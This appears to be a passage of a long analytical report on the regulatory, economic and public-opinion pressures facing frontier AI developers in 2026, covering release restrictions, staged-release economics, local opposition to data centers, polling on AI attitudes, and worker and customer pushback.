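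States can also reserve certain work for licensed people. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with penalties for companies of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Rules like this leave the model on sale but remove part of its market. One such law matters little to a company with billions of dollars in monthly revenue. But if many states reserved large parts of medicine, law and accounting, the companies might sell far less than they expected when they made their compute commitments, even if no government blocked a release.

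Governments can also delay a foreign company's model by restricting the company's access to chips. An example is the Commerce Department's November rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule as extending controls from chip shipments to the remote supply of computing power. The rule does not cover the use of finished models, so it does not settle the legal question about Fable 5.

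The rule may already be delaying Chinese models. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* cites unnamed people who say Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into early 2027 or later, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K4 to about the middle of the year. GLM-5.5's delay is partly due to better American defenses against distillation. If these forecasts are right, American companies have somewhat longer release windows, and a delay imposed at home would hurt them less.

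### Duties to report

The main state laws on frontier models do not let officials block a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, describe each new frontier model when they release it, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

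New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The fines in both states are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York can fine companies up to $3 million for repeat violations.

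State reporting rules can still delay a release indirectly, even though they give states no power over it. If a developer has to disclose a serious incident within three days, federal officials can learn of a danger while the model is new, and they may respond with a request or an export control letter.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than the state laws because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* calls the accord a commitment to self-police. An auditor could advise a company to delay a release, but the company would make the decision.

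### The economic case for releasing in stages

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models when a government should limit a release, in an economy with one developer and N identical households. Each user of the AI gains a benefit u and faces an expected personal harm r. Each user also causes an expected harm h to every household and to the developer, for example by making fraud or cyberattacks more common.

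The developer can charge each user up to u − r, and it feels only its own share of the wider harm. It therefore releases the AI to everyone if:

u − r ≥ h

Society bears the harm to all N households and the developer, so an immediate release to everyone benefits society only if:

u − r ≥ (N + 1) × h

Suppose there are 999 households and u − r is $100. The developer would release the AI as long as h was no more than $100. But the release affects 1,000 parties, counting the developer, so society gains only if h is 10 cents or less. If h is between 10 cents and $100, the developer would release an AI that does more harm than good.

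Making the developer pay for the damage would solve this problem if everyone agreed on the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose a release would earn $5 billion and might cause $100 billion of damage. If the public puts the chance of that damage at 10%, the expected damage is $10 billion, and the release should not go ahead. But a developer that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $1 billion, so it releases the product anyway. It may also be unable to pay if the damage occurs.

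An upfront tax could correct for this optimism, but the government would have to know what the developer believed. If the tax were lower for cautious developers, an optimistic one could claim to be cautious.

The proposed solution has two stages. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the release to a set number of users and observes the results. It then either allows a full release or withdraws the product. A larger trial is more likely to reveal a problem, but it exposes more people to it, and each extra user raises that chance by less. In one version of the formula, a trial with 10,000 users is certain to produce information, while a trial with 2,500 has a 50% chance. The regulator picks the size at which the expected harm from one more user equals the value of the information gained.

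In their model, this policy produces the best possible result for society. An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), revised in September 2024, made a weaker claim. In that version, the developer also chose how advanced to make the AI, and staged approval could not guarantee a good choice. The 2025 version takes the AI as given, so it supports controlling the release of a finished model but doesn't show how such control would change what companies build next.

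The model also leaves out much of what makes delay expensive for AI companies. The developer has no compute commitments and no rivals, so it does not lose a release window during the trial. The model also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the product afterward. That is realistic for Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off in an evening, but not for open models that people have already downloaded. The paper shows why society might want to limit a release, but it has little evidence on whether a company in its final scale-up phase could afford it.

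The events of June looked like a staged release in reverse. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public first, and the limited release to about 100 institutions came after the government intervened. Customers had to stop using a product they had already started to build on. A trial before launch would have spared them that disruption, and Anthropic would have learned sooner what the government wanted.

### Proposals for a formal power to block releases

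Anthropic wants the government to have legal power to stop unsafe releases, even though the government used a doubtful version of that power against it. In its June 12 statement, the company called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei went further in an essay on November 30, 2026, proposing that companies assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, and that government agencies or licensed organizations test models. A regulator could then ban the release of a model that was too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

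In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Scripps News reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei as saying that such setbacks had led to "costly delays". No official had ordered the delay or the pause. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

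A formal power would make restrictions more predictable and would also apply to Anthropic's rivals. Companies would be less likely to overturn a restriction in court, since officials would no longer have to rely on a strained reading of export rules to restrict a chatbot. The effect on the companies' finances would depend largely on deadlines. A developer could plan its release around the test if the regulator had 30 days to test a model and the standard was published in advance. But if the regulator could extend the review whenever it wanted, investors would face the same uncertainty as in June 2026.

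## Whether local opposition can limit computing capacity

A town council can refuse to host the machines that run an AI model, though it can't stop a company from releasing the model. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). How much computing capacity the companies lose this way is less clear, and two widely quoted counts seem to contradict each other.

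### How opponents stop a data center

Developers measure a data center's size by the electricity it can draw. A large one draws 100 megawatts (MW) or more, and the biggest AI campuses draw more than a gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW. A developer needs a series of approvals to build a data center, and opponents can contest each one.

1. **Land use.** The developer finds a site and asks the town or county to allow a data center there. Local officials can refuse, attach conditions such as a limit on noise, or adopt a moratorium while they write new rules.
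2. **Tax terms.** Many developers ask for tax breaks, which gives residents an early chance to object. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it, as McEntush (2026), in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*, recounts.
3. **Grid connection.** The utility or grid operator studies whether its lines and power plants can serve the site, what upgrades that would take, and who should pay. McEntush, who writes for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says almost every large new customer now requires an upgrade. A state can hold up many projects at once by pausing these approvals.
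4. **Water and air permits.** State agencies usually issue these. A developer that builds its own gas plant to avoid waiting for the grid needs an air permit for the plant.
5. **Lawsuits.** Opponents can ask a judge to overturn an approval, for example because officials skipped a required hearing. Even a weak case can cost months if lenders won't release money until it ends.
6. **Votes.** Residents can petition for a ballot measure or remove officials from office. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, did both in November. About 67% backed a charter amendment aimed at a 1.4 GW campus planned by Meta, and they recalled the mayor and two other commissioners, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*.

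Most of these methods work best before construction starts. State law often protects a project that already has its final approvals, and most moratoriums affect only projects still waiting for theirs. About half of the US capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction, according to *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) by the consultancy Rystad Energy. Rystad estimates that only 16% of the planned capacity it expects companies to build still needs approval.

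### What residents object to

*Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) cites a poll in which support for having a data center nearby fell from 43% to 21% in a year. In a Pew survey, six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data center in their area (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers by position. Opposing posts outnumbered supportive ones by 2.6 to 1. About 43% of the opposing arguments concerned the use of scarce resources such as water and power, and 34% concerned secrecy and disputes over how officials chose the site. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, but the complaint about secrecy has some basis. By June 2026, only 28 of 377 companies had answered a Texas survey about their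 resource use, according to McEntush.

A developer can meet some local objections by paying for grid upgrades, using less water or telling residents more about the project. These objections make a data center more expensive but don't prevent it. Other residents don't want a data center nearby on any terms, and the developer can satisfy them only by going elsewhere.

### Two counts of the damage

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The firm's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 during the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. The count of blocked or delayed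 projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reached a very different conclusion in October after checking individual projects in places with moratoriums, including more than 300 local ones. Developers planned about 21 GW of data centers in those places, but SemiAnalysis expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* attributes about 1.5 GW of this to local bans and 0.8 GW to a statewide pause in New York. The delayed projects equal about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027. SemiAnalysis left out the pause on state permits in Texas.

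The gap exists partly because SemiAnalysis examined moratoriums, while Data Center Watch counts projects that local opposition disrupted by any means. Data Center Watch's larger count would include a project whose developer withdrew after an angry hearing or lost a zoning vote, even if the town had no moratorium. The SemiAnalysis result therefore shows that moratoriums have had little effect so far, but it is much weaker evidence about opposition as a whole.

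Data Center Watch's free summary doesn't define "delayed", and the firm sells its project-level data. A project that waits two months for another hearing might count the same as one the developer abandons. SemiAnalysis tried to judge whether each project would open later than it otherwise would have.

Many of the proposals that opponents defeat would probably never have led to a data center. Rystad expects companies to add 121 GW of the 300 GW they have announced for 2027 to 2030, or about 40%. In Texas, requests from large new customers to connect to the grid rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026, more than five times the state's record demand. McEntush explains that developers routinely apply for several sites at once, often without a customer for any of them. A developer that needs one site might apply in five counties. If four refuse, opponents can claim four blocked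 projects, although the developer still builds as much as it intended.

SemiAnalysis found that moratoriums tend not to cover the site, permit or timeline of the projects they might stop. For example, a town's ban doesn't affect a campus just outside town. A county's pause on new applications comes too late if the developer already has its permit, and a six-month pause doesn't delay a developer that won't need the permit for a year.

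The two firms' figures are also in different units, gigawatts for SemiAnalysis and dollars for the other. Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, is due to cost $165 billion for 2.45 GW, or about $67 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 75 disputed projects, valued at $130 billion, would provide only 1.9 GW, less than SemiAnalysis expects moratoriums to delay. That averages 26 MW per project, which seems too small, so the announced values probably leave out most of the chips. If they covered only buildings and electrical equipment, at an assumed $12 billion per gigawatt, the projects would total about 11 GW.

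Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis both earn money from this subject. Data Center Watch's reports are worth more to customers if opposition is a serious threat, while SemiAnalysis's readers include investors in the build-out. SemiAnalysis has the better method for estimating lost capacity because it examined projects one by one. Rystad expects, based on its own forecasts, that new official pauses will delay 1 to 3 GW, depending mainly on what Texas does.

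Data Center Watch's figures also suggest that the number of bans is a poor measure of their effect. A dashboard run by the newsletter Interconnected listed 55 active local moratoriums in April 2026 and 183 by early August. Over roughly the same period, the value of the disrupted projects that Data Center Watch counted fell by almost half. One quarter is too short to show a lasting decline, and a few very large projects can change the total, but bans and disrupted investment did not rise together over this period.

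SemiAnalysis's estimate is also open to question. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies consider 40 GW a year in 2027 and 2028 almost impossible and 15 to 20 GW more realistic, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД*. If they are right, 2.3 GW is about 12% to 15% of a year's additions, though shortages might have delayed the same three projects anyway.

### What states and Congress have done

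State governments can affect far more capacity than towns can, because they control many permits and oversee the grid. The table lists the main acts and proposals as of late November 2026.

| Act or proposal | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York order, July 2026 | No new state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | In force until the state completes a review |
| Texas grid pause, August 2026 | No approvals for new large data center connections | In force, with an audit report due on December 10 |
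| Texas permit pause, September 2026 | No air permits or other state environmental permits for data centers | Ended in mid-November, but the next governor has promised a new pause |
| Maine bill, spring 2026 | A statewide moratorium | Governor Janet Mills vetoed it |
| Proposals in Congress | A national moratorium, and a separate bill on grid costs | Not law |

New York's order is narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. It doesn't affect local permits, applications the state had accepted as complete before July 14, or sites used mainly for medical care or certain research. Governor Kathy Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order contains no deadline, according to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*. Officials don't have to publish their full proposals on grid connection until February 12, 2027. By May, developers had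 asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers in the state, but SemiAnalysis expects the order to delay only 0.8 GW. Hochul chose the order over a stricter bill from the legislature that would have covered data centers of 20 MW or more. *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Coen, 2026) describes the order as the first of its kind, since Maine's bill had failed that spring.

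Texas matters more because developers plan to build so much there. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, effectively froze new grid connections in August while the grid operator, ERCOT, audited the requests. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits too. The agency resumed normal reviews in November, weeks before ERCOT was due to publish its findings. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

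Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office on January 19, 2027. She has promised a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Republicans still control the state Senate, so she will need a deal with them. Rystad estimates that a pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of capacity. If the pauses continued for another year, they would delay more than 10 GW, and the United States would have about 170 GW of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

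Cleanview, which sells data on planned projects, gives a much larger number of 158.6 GW, or 41% of planned national capacity. This is the capacity planned in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. It counts all capacity that a pause could affect, including many proposals that companies may never build. Cleanview expects the new governors to pause construction temporarily and write new rules. Its figures suggest that OpenAI is more exposed than its rivals, because all of OpenAI's planned projects are in states where the new governor campaigned for a pause.

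A national moratorium would leave American developers with no friendlier state to move to. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, according to *Amerykanie mówią 'dość'*, an article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, who write for More Perfect Union, a media group that opposes the build-out, report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that at least 47 candidates who supported the idea won seats in Congress in November. Forty-seven is under a tenth of Congress, and President Trump, who wants more data centers, could veto a bill. A milder Senate bill would stop utilities from charging other customers for the power and grid upgrades that data centers of 20 MW or more need, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *China, America’s Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*.

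### The ballot measures of November 2026

The measures that voters approved ranged from permanent bans to extra hearings. Many capped the size of data centers, typically at 25 MW, or applied only for a fixed period, such as 180 days. At least six places banned data centers outright, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), whose headline overstates the result. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that bans won 76% of the vote in Urbana, Ohio, and 77% in Hubbard, Ohio.

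The industry's one clear victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before officials approve large industrial projects. Trackers include different measures, and some list as many as 47, but every tracker shows that the industry lost far more often than it won.

These votes are a poor guide to national opinion. Slade and colleagues report 265,967 votes on local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. But more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), which means that many were in places where residents were already angry enough to collect signatures. In an October statewide poll in Ohio, a smaller majority, 55%, opposed data centers in their communities.

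The measures also directly affect little capacity. Cleanview estimates the total at 1.6 to 1.9 GW among projects of known size, and Meta's campus in Piqua probably accounts for most of that. The recalls could have a larger effect if officials elsewhere start refusing projects to protect their jobs. On election night, Effingham County in Georgia postponed a decision on a 3.2 GW OpenAI campus by two weeks. Counts of moratoriums leave out such decisions, though one may affect more capacity than all the ballot measures combined.

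### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Project Jupiter shows how opponents can endanger a campus that is already under construction. Stack Infrastructure, which belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, is developing the site in southern New Mexico. Oracle is the main tenant, and OpenAI is supposed to use the machines.

The site is in a desert, so its designers chose fuel cells, which produce electricity from natural gas by a chemical reaction and need very little water. The gas has to come through a new 17-mile pipeline. The pipeline's planned completion slipped from August 2026 to February 2027 after state regulators refused to approve it.

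In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer a notice invoking force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent the contract from being carried out. Bloomberg reported that the notice was meant to let Oracle suspend certain payments if the campus missed its planned 2028 opening, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026). Shares in Oracle and Blue Owl fell 4%, and the fuel cell maker's shares fell 6%.

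Oracle's notice concerned who would pay if the campus, which was not yet late, fell behind schedule. Oracle did not cancel the project. If the clause works as Oracle hopes, the developer and its lenders will bear more of the cost of a delay. A delay would still leave OpenAI without 2.45 GW that it had expected to use.

Deb Haaland, who won the governor's race in November, wrote that the project would "not exist" under her. According to Cleanview, most of the campus is already under construction, but the air permit for its power plant is still pending. She might therefore be able to keep the campus idle by refusing that permit.

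The state's bargaining power grows as the developer spends more, a problem economists call hold-up. Nieboer, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, estimates that a site with its hardware delivered but no power costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt for each year it stands idle. Before construction starts, a year of delay costs less than $1 million per megawatt. For a 2.45 GW campus, that is less than $2.5 billion before construction, compared with $21 billion to $36 billion once all the hardware has arrived. A developer facing the larger cost would probably agree to pay for a lot of clean energy or local infrastructure to avoid the delay.

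### Shortages of power, equipment and labor

Data centers were running late before most of the bans existed. In 2025, developers delayed 26% of the capacity they had announced (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). The research firm Sightline Climate predicted in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of that year's projects would be late or never open. Developers planned to finish 140 projects totaling 16 GW, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline cited shortages of power and electrical equipment as well as local opposition.

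Some newspapers turned this into a claim that half of the year's capacity had been canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, object to that claim and urge analysts to go through every filing. They work for SemiAnalysis, which has consistently been more optimistic about construction than its competitors.

Rystad expects the projects planned for 2027 and 2028 to add about 72 GW of capacity, but it expects slow construction to push nearly a third of that past its planned year. That is a little under 24 GW, roughly eight times the 3 GW that a long pause in Texas would delay. Builders have trouble finding skilled workers, gas turbines and transformers. Introl, a data center contractor, gives waits of 128 to 144 weeks for large transformers in its post *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*.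 The supply of chips could also limit capacity. In *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, Zeitlin reports an analyst at Modo Energy as saying that, if Hinojosa spares projects that already have permits, anyone worried about Texas should think more about chips.

A moratorium delays a project only if it holds up the slowest step. Suppose a developer orders a transformer that will take 128 weeks to arrive, and the county then imposes a 52-week moratorium. If the developer can wait for both at once, the moratorium causes no delay. But if its lenders won't pay for the transformer until the county issues a permit, the project opens a year late. Opposition would therefore delay projects more if equipment shortages eased, because permits would more often be the slowest step.

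The causes are also hard to separate because shortages create opposition. Residents fear higher bills when the grid is short of power, and politicians respond by pausing new connections. Developers then plan their own gas plants, which need air permits and give neighbors another reason to object. In New Mexico, Project Jupiter could lack power because the state refused a pipeline, and an analyst could reasonably count that as either a power shortage or a political defeat.

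### Where the projects can go

Developers move some projects elsewhere when a place rejects them. Jefferies found that developers were shifting projects to regions with easier permits and grid connections, citing Texas, where companies announced 14 GW of new data centers in a single quarter. A few months later, Texas paused its approvals. Developers can still try states such as Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, where candidates who supported moratoriums lost in November. But a developer that moves has to find land and power again, and may join the back of another queue for a grid connection.

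Developers can avoid some local zoning by building on federal land. In July 2025, the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including ones in Idaho and Tennessee. A private developer there would still need electricity, and often state permits for any power plant it built.

Moving a project abroad takes it outside American politics, but it can face opposition there too. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia just after the election. It had to stop work on two data centers in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

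Developers who generate power on site can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they depend more on state environmental agencies. Cleanview calculates that projects with on-site gas plants account for 56.1 GW of the planned capacity in states that may impose pauses, including 45 GW in Texas. Companies in Texas already have permits for about 24 GW of such plants, and the state could approve another 6 to 10 GW before Hinojosa takes office, according to The Crude Life's *Texas Restarts Data Center Permitting*.

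OpenAI and Anthropic have also been looking for small sites of 20 to 30 MW while their largest sites face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Some of the small sites would fit under the 25 MW limits that many towns adopted, and all would fall below New York's threshold. But a company would need almost a hundred 25 MW sites to match Project Jupiter, and it would have to win over the neighbors at each one.

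### A higher price for capacity

The evidence so far suggests that local opposition raises the price of computing capacity and moves some of it elsewhere, but will remove little before the end of 2028, because so much is already under construction and many of the defeated proposals were speculative. Capacity planned for 2029 and 2030 is more exposed because much of it still needs approvals. Even so, in Rystad's harsher scenario for Texas, total US capacity would be only about 4% lower at the end of 2029. The loss could be much larger if several big states paused approvals for years at the same time, or if Congress stopped construction nationwide.

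New rules on who pays for the grid will probably outlast the moratoriums. Virginia will require large customers who sign contracts from January 2027 to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. New York has suggested that developers contribute $1 million per megawatt to host communities, according to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). These sums are small beside the $67 million per megawatt that Project Jupiter is due to cost, but they could drive out speculative developers, who would have to commit the money before they had a tenant. As new sites get harder to approve, owners of sites that already have permits and power can charge AI companies more rent.

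Investors reacted more strongly than one would expect from the capacity forecasts. In the days after the election, shares in the data center company CoreWeave fell almost 19% and Oracle's fell 9%, according to Zeitlin. Some of the drop may have come from fear of other things Democrats might do. But if investors keep demanding a higher return from data center builders, that could cost the AI companies more than the fees and collateral do.

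The new grid contracts also make the companies more vulnerable to the blocked releases that Ball fears. Nieboer compared ten utilities' terms for very large customers. Eight charge for 70% to 90% of the contracted power over 10 to 20 years, whether or not the customer uses it. Suppose a data center contracts for 1,000 MW with a minimum charge of 80%. If a government blocked its tenant's models and the site needed only 300 MW, somebody would still have to pay for 800 MW. Residents who demand such terms want to avoid paying for an abandoned data center, but the terms also add to the bills that continue when an AI company's sales stop.

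## Whether public hostility turns into lasting refusal

Public hostility reduces AI companies' income only if workers, customers or voters keep acting on it after the first outcry. People can vote against a data center and still use the AI models that run in one. Americans have viewed AI unfavorably for three years, and their use of it has grown throughout that time.

### What Americans say about AI

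Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures for young adults come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

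| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, more concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| All adults, more excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Under 30, more concerned | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |

Almost all of the national rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Concern has barely changed since, which suggests that it is lasting but no longer spreading. Among young adults, however, it has risen by 16 points in two years and is now about as high as in most older groups.

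Jobs are a large part of the worry. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a larger survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that four in ten expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected it to do good. About 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

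None of these questions measures what people would give up to slow AI down, or how much they care about it compared with other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that voters in an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI among their concerns.

### Why people use what they dislike

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. About a quarter used them daily. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in October 2025, twice as many as in February of that year.

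Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms that had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. A broader version of the question has since given higher figures. The survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, so it is a poor guide to how much businesses spend on AI.

Most adults under 30 use chatbots, and most are more concerned than excited about AI, so at least some of the users in that age group must also be worried.

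One reason for the overlap is that a person who refuses to use AI loses its benefits and changes almost nothing. Suppose a chatbot saves an accountant two hours a week, and she believes AI will eventually destroy thousands of accounting jobs. If she stops using it, she loses the two hours, but the jobs are in just as much danger because her competitors still use it. She might vote for a law that restrained everyone and still use the chatbot until it passed.

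People also judge their own experience separately from the effect on society. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. Some people also use AI without much choice. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and some employees use AI because their manager expects it.

People can oppose new data centers while still using existing ones. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan describes focus groups in which he explained that data centers run services such as Netflix and GPS navigation. Some participants replied that those services already worked fine, so they saw no need for more data centers. That attitude threatens AI companies' growth more than their present sales.

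### How organizations respond to protest

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people made a specific demand of an organization that built, used or oversaw an AI system. They drew the cases from an incident database, earlier research and the press, and found six common responses:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
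| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise, a driverless car company, at first left out of a report to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict who can complain, and where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York firm |
| Defend the system | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting care budgets was a trade secret |
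| Concede a little, or late | Amazon continued a disputed practice while it appealed a fine |

These tactics often fail in the end, but they use up the protesters' time and money. The Idaho dispute has lasted 14 years. Residents won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace its formula, but the state still hadn't finished replacing it in 2026.

Organizations gave way quickly when the harm was immediate, it was clear whose decision had caused it, and they had an easy alternative. The British government could replace the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments, and did so within the year. None of these conditions held for a 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause their most advanced work. Its signatories feared harms that had not happened yet, and they asked a whole industry to suspend its main business.

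A frontier developer can usually drop one use of its model without losing much, so by this reasoning protesters are more likely to change what it sells than to stop it from selling. But the study can't show how often protesters succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes and stopped adding cases once new ones revealed nothing different.

### Workers

Google's employees have tried to stop two government contracts, with opposite results. In 2018, thousands of them protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analyzed drone footage for the US military, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Employees later campaigned against Project Nimbus, which supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google kept that contract and fired dozens of protesters. Pi and colleagues point out that the contract's terms prevent Google from withdrawing the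 service.

Google employees' successful protest against Project Maven did not stop the military from using AI. Google lost the work, and the Pentagon continued the project with Google's competitors.

Unions can put limits on AI into a contract. The best-known American example followed a 148-day strike by film and television writers in 2023. Their agreement with the studios included these terms:

- AI can't count as a writer, and its output can't count as source material. A studio that hands a writer a chatbot's draft has to treat the writer's script as original work, and can't pay the lower fee for a rewrite.
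- A studio can't require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to, if the studio agrees.
- A studio has to tell writers when it gives them material that AI produced.
- The union kept the right to argue that studios may not train AI on its members' scripts. The contract didn't settle the question.

The agreement protected writers' pay and credit but left studios free to use AI for other work. It expired on May 1, 2026, so writers had to bargain over its limits on AI again less than three years after the strike.

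A contract like this costs AI developers very little. If it had stopped 11,500 writers from each buying a $200 monthly subscription, the lost sales would be $27.6 million a year. Anthropic took in that much about every three and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. Refusal through such contracts would have to spread across many occupations to matter, but only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union in 2024.

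Some workers want a share of AI's profits but don't object to AI itself. Axios reports that employees of the chipmaker Samsung threatened to strike in May 2026 over their share of the windfall from AI chips, then reached a deal. Such disputes could interrupt the supply of chips or raise their price, but the workers gain more if the industry keeps growing.

Laws could protect workers who have no union. New York passed one in 2024 that protects state employees when agencies adopt automated decision systems. Private employers would be harder to cover. Mills quotes Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, who suggests rules on layoffs caused by AI but concedes that it would be hard to establish which ones automation caused.

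### Customers

Pressure from users and their families led Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, to restrict minors' chats, though it kept its adult users. Several families sued over harm to teenagers, public-interest groups coordinated their cases, and the company imposed the restrictions before any of the lawsuits had ended.

The language-learning app Duolingo conceded less to its critics. In April 2025 it announced that it would phase out contractors for work that AI could do, and angry users deleted the app. Within weeks its chief executive denied that AI would replace employees, but the company kept producing courses with AI. It had 40% more daily users in the second quarter than a year earlier. Growth had been faster in the first quarter, and the chief executive attributed some of the slowdown to his remarks, so the boycott probably slowed growth slightly.

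A consumer boycott would put even less pressure on Anthropic. Businesses supply about four-fifths of its revenue, and only 6% of American adults used Claude in February. If a boycott drove away customers who provided a quarter of the remaining fifth, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue. OpenAI is more exposed because 44% of adults use ChatGPT, but many of them pay nothing, and the company saves computing costs when a free user leaves.

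Some business customers abandon AI tools, often for ordinary reasons. Starbucks dropped an AI stock-counting system after less than a year because it kept miscounting milk and syrup, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s reality check has finally arrived*. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months after giving thousands of developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and began to question the expense.

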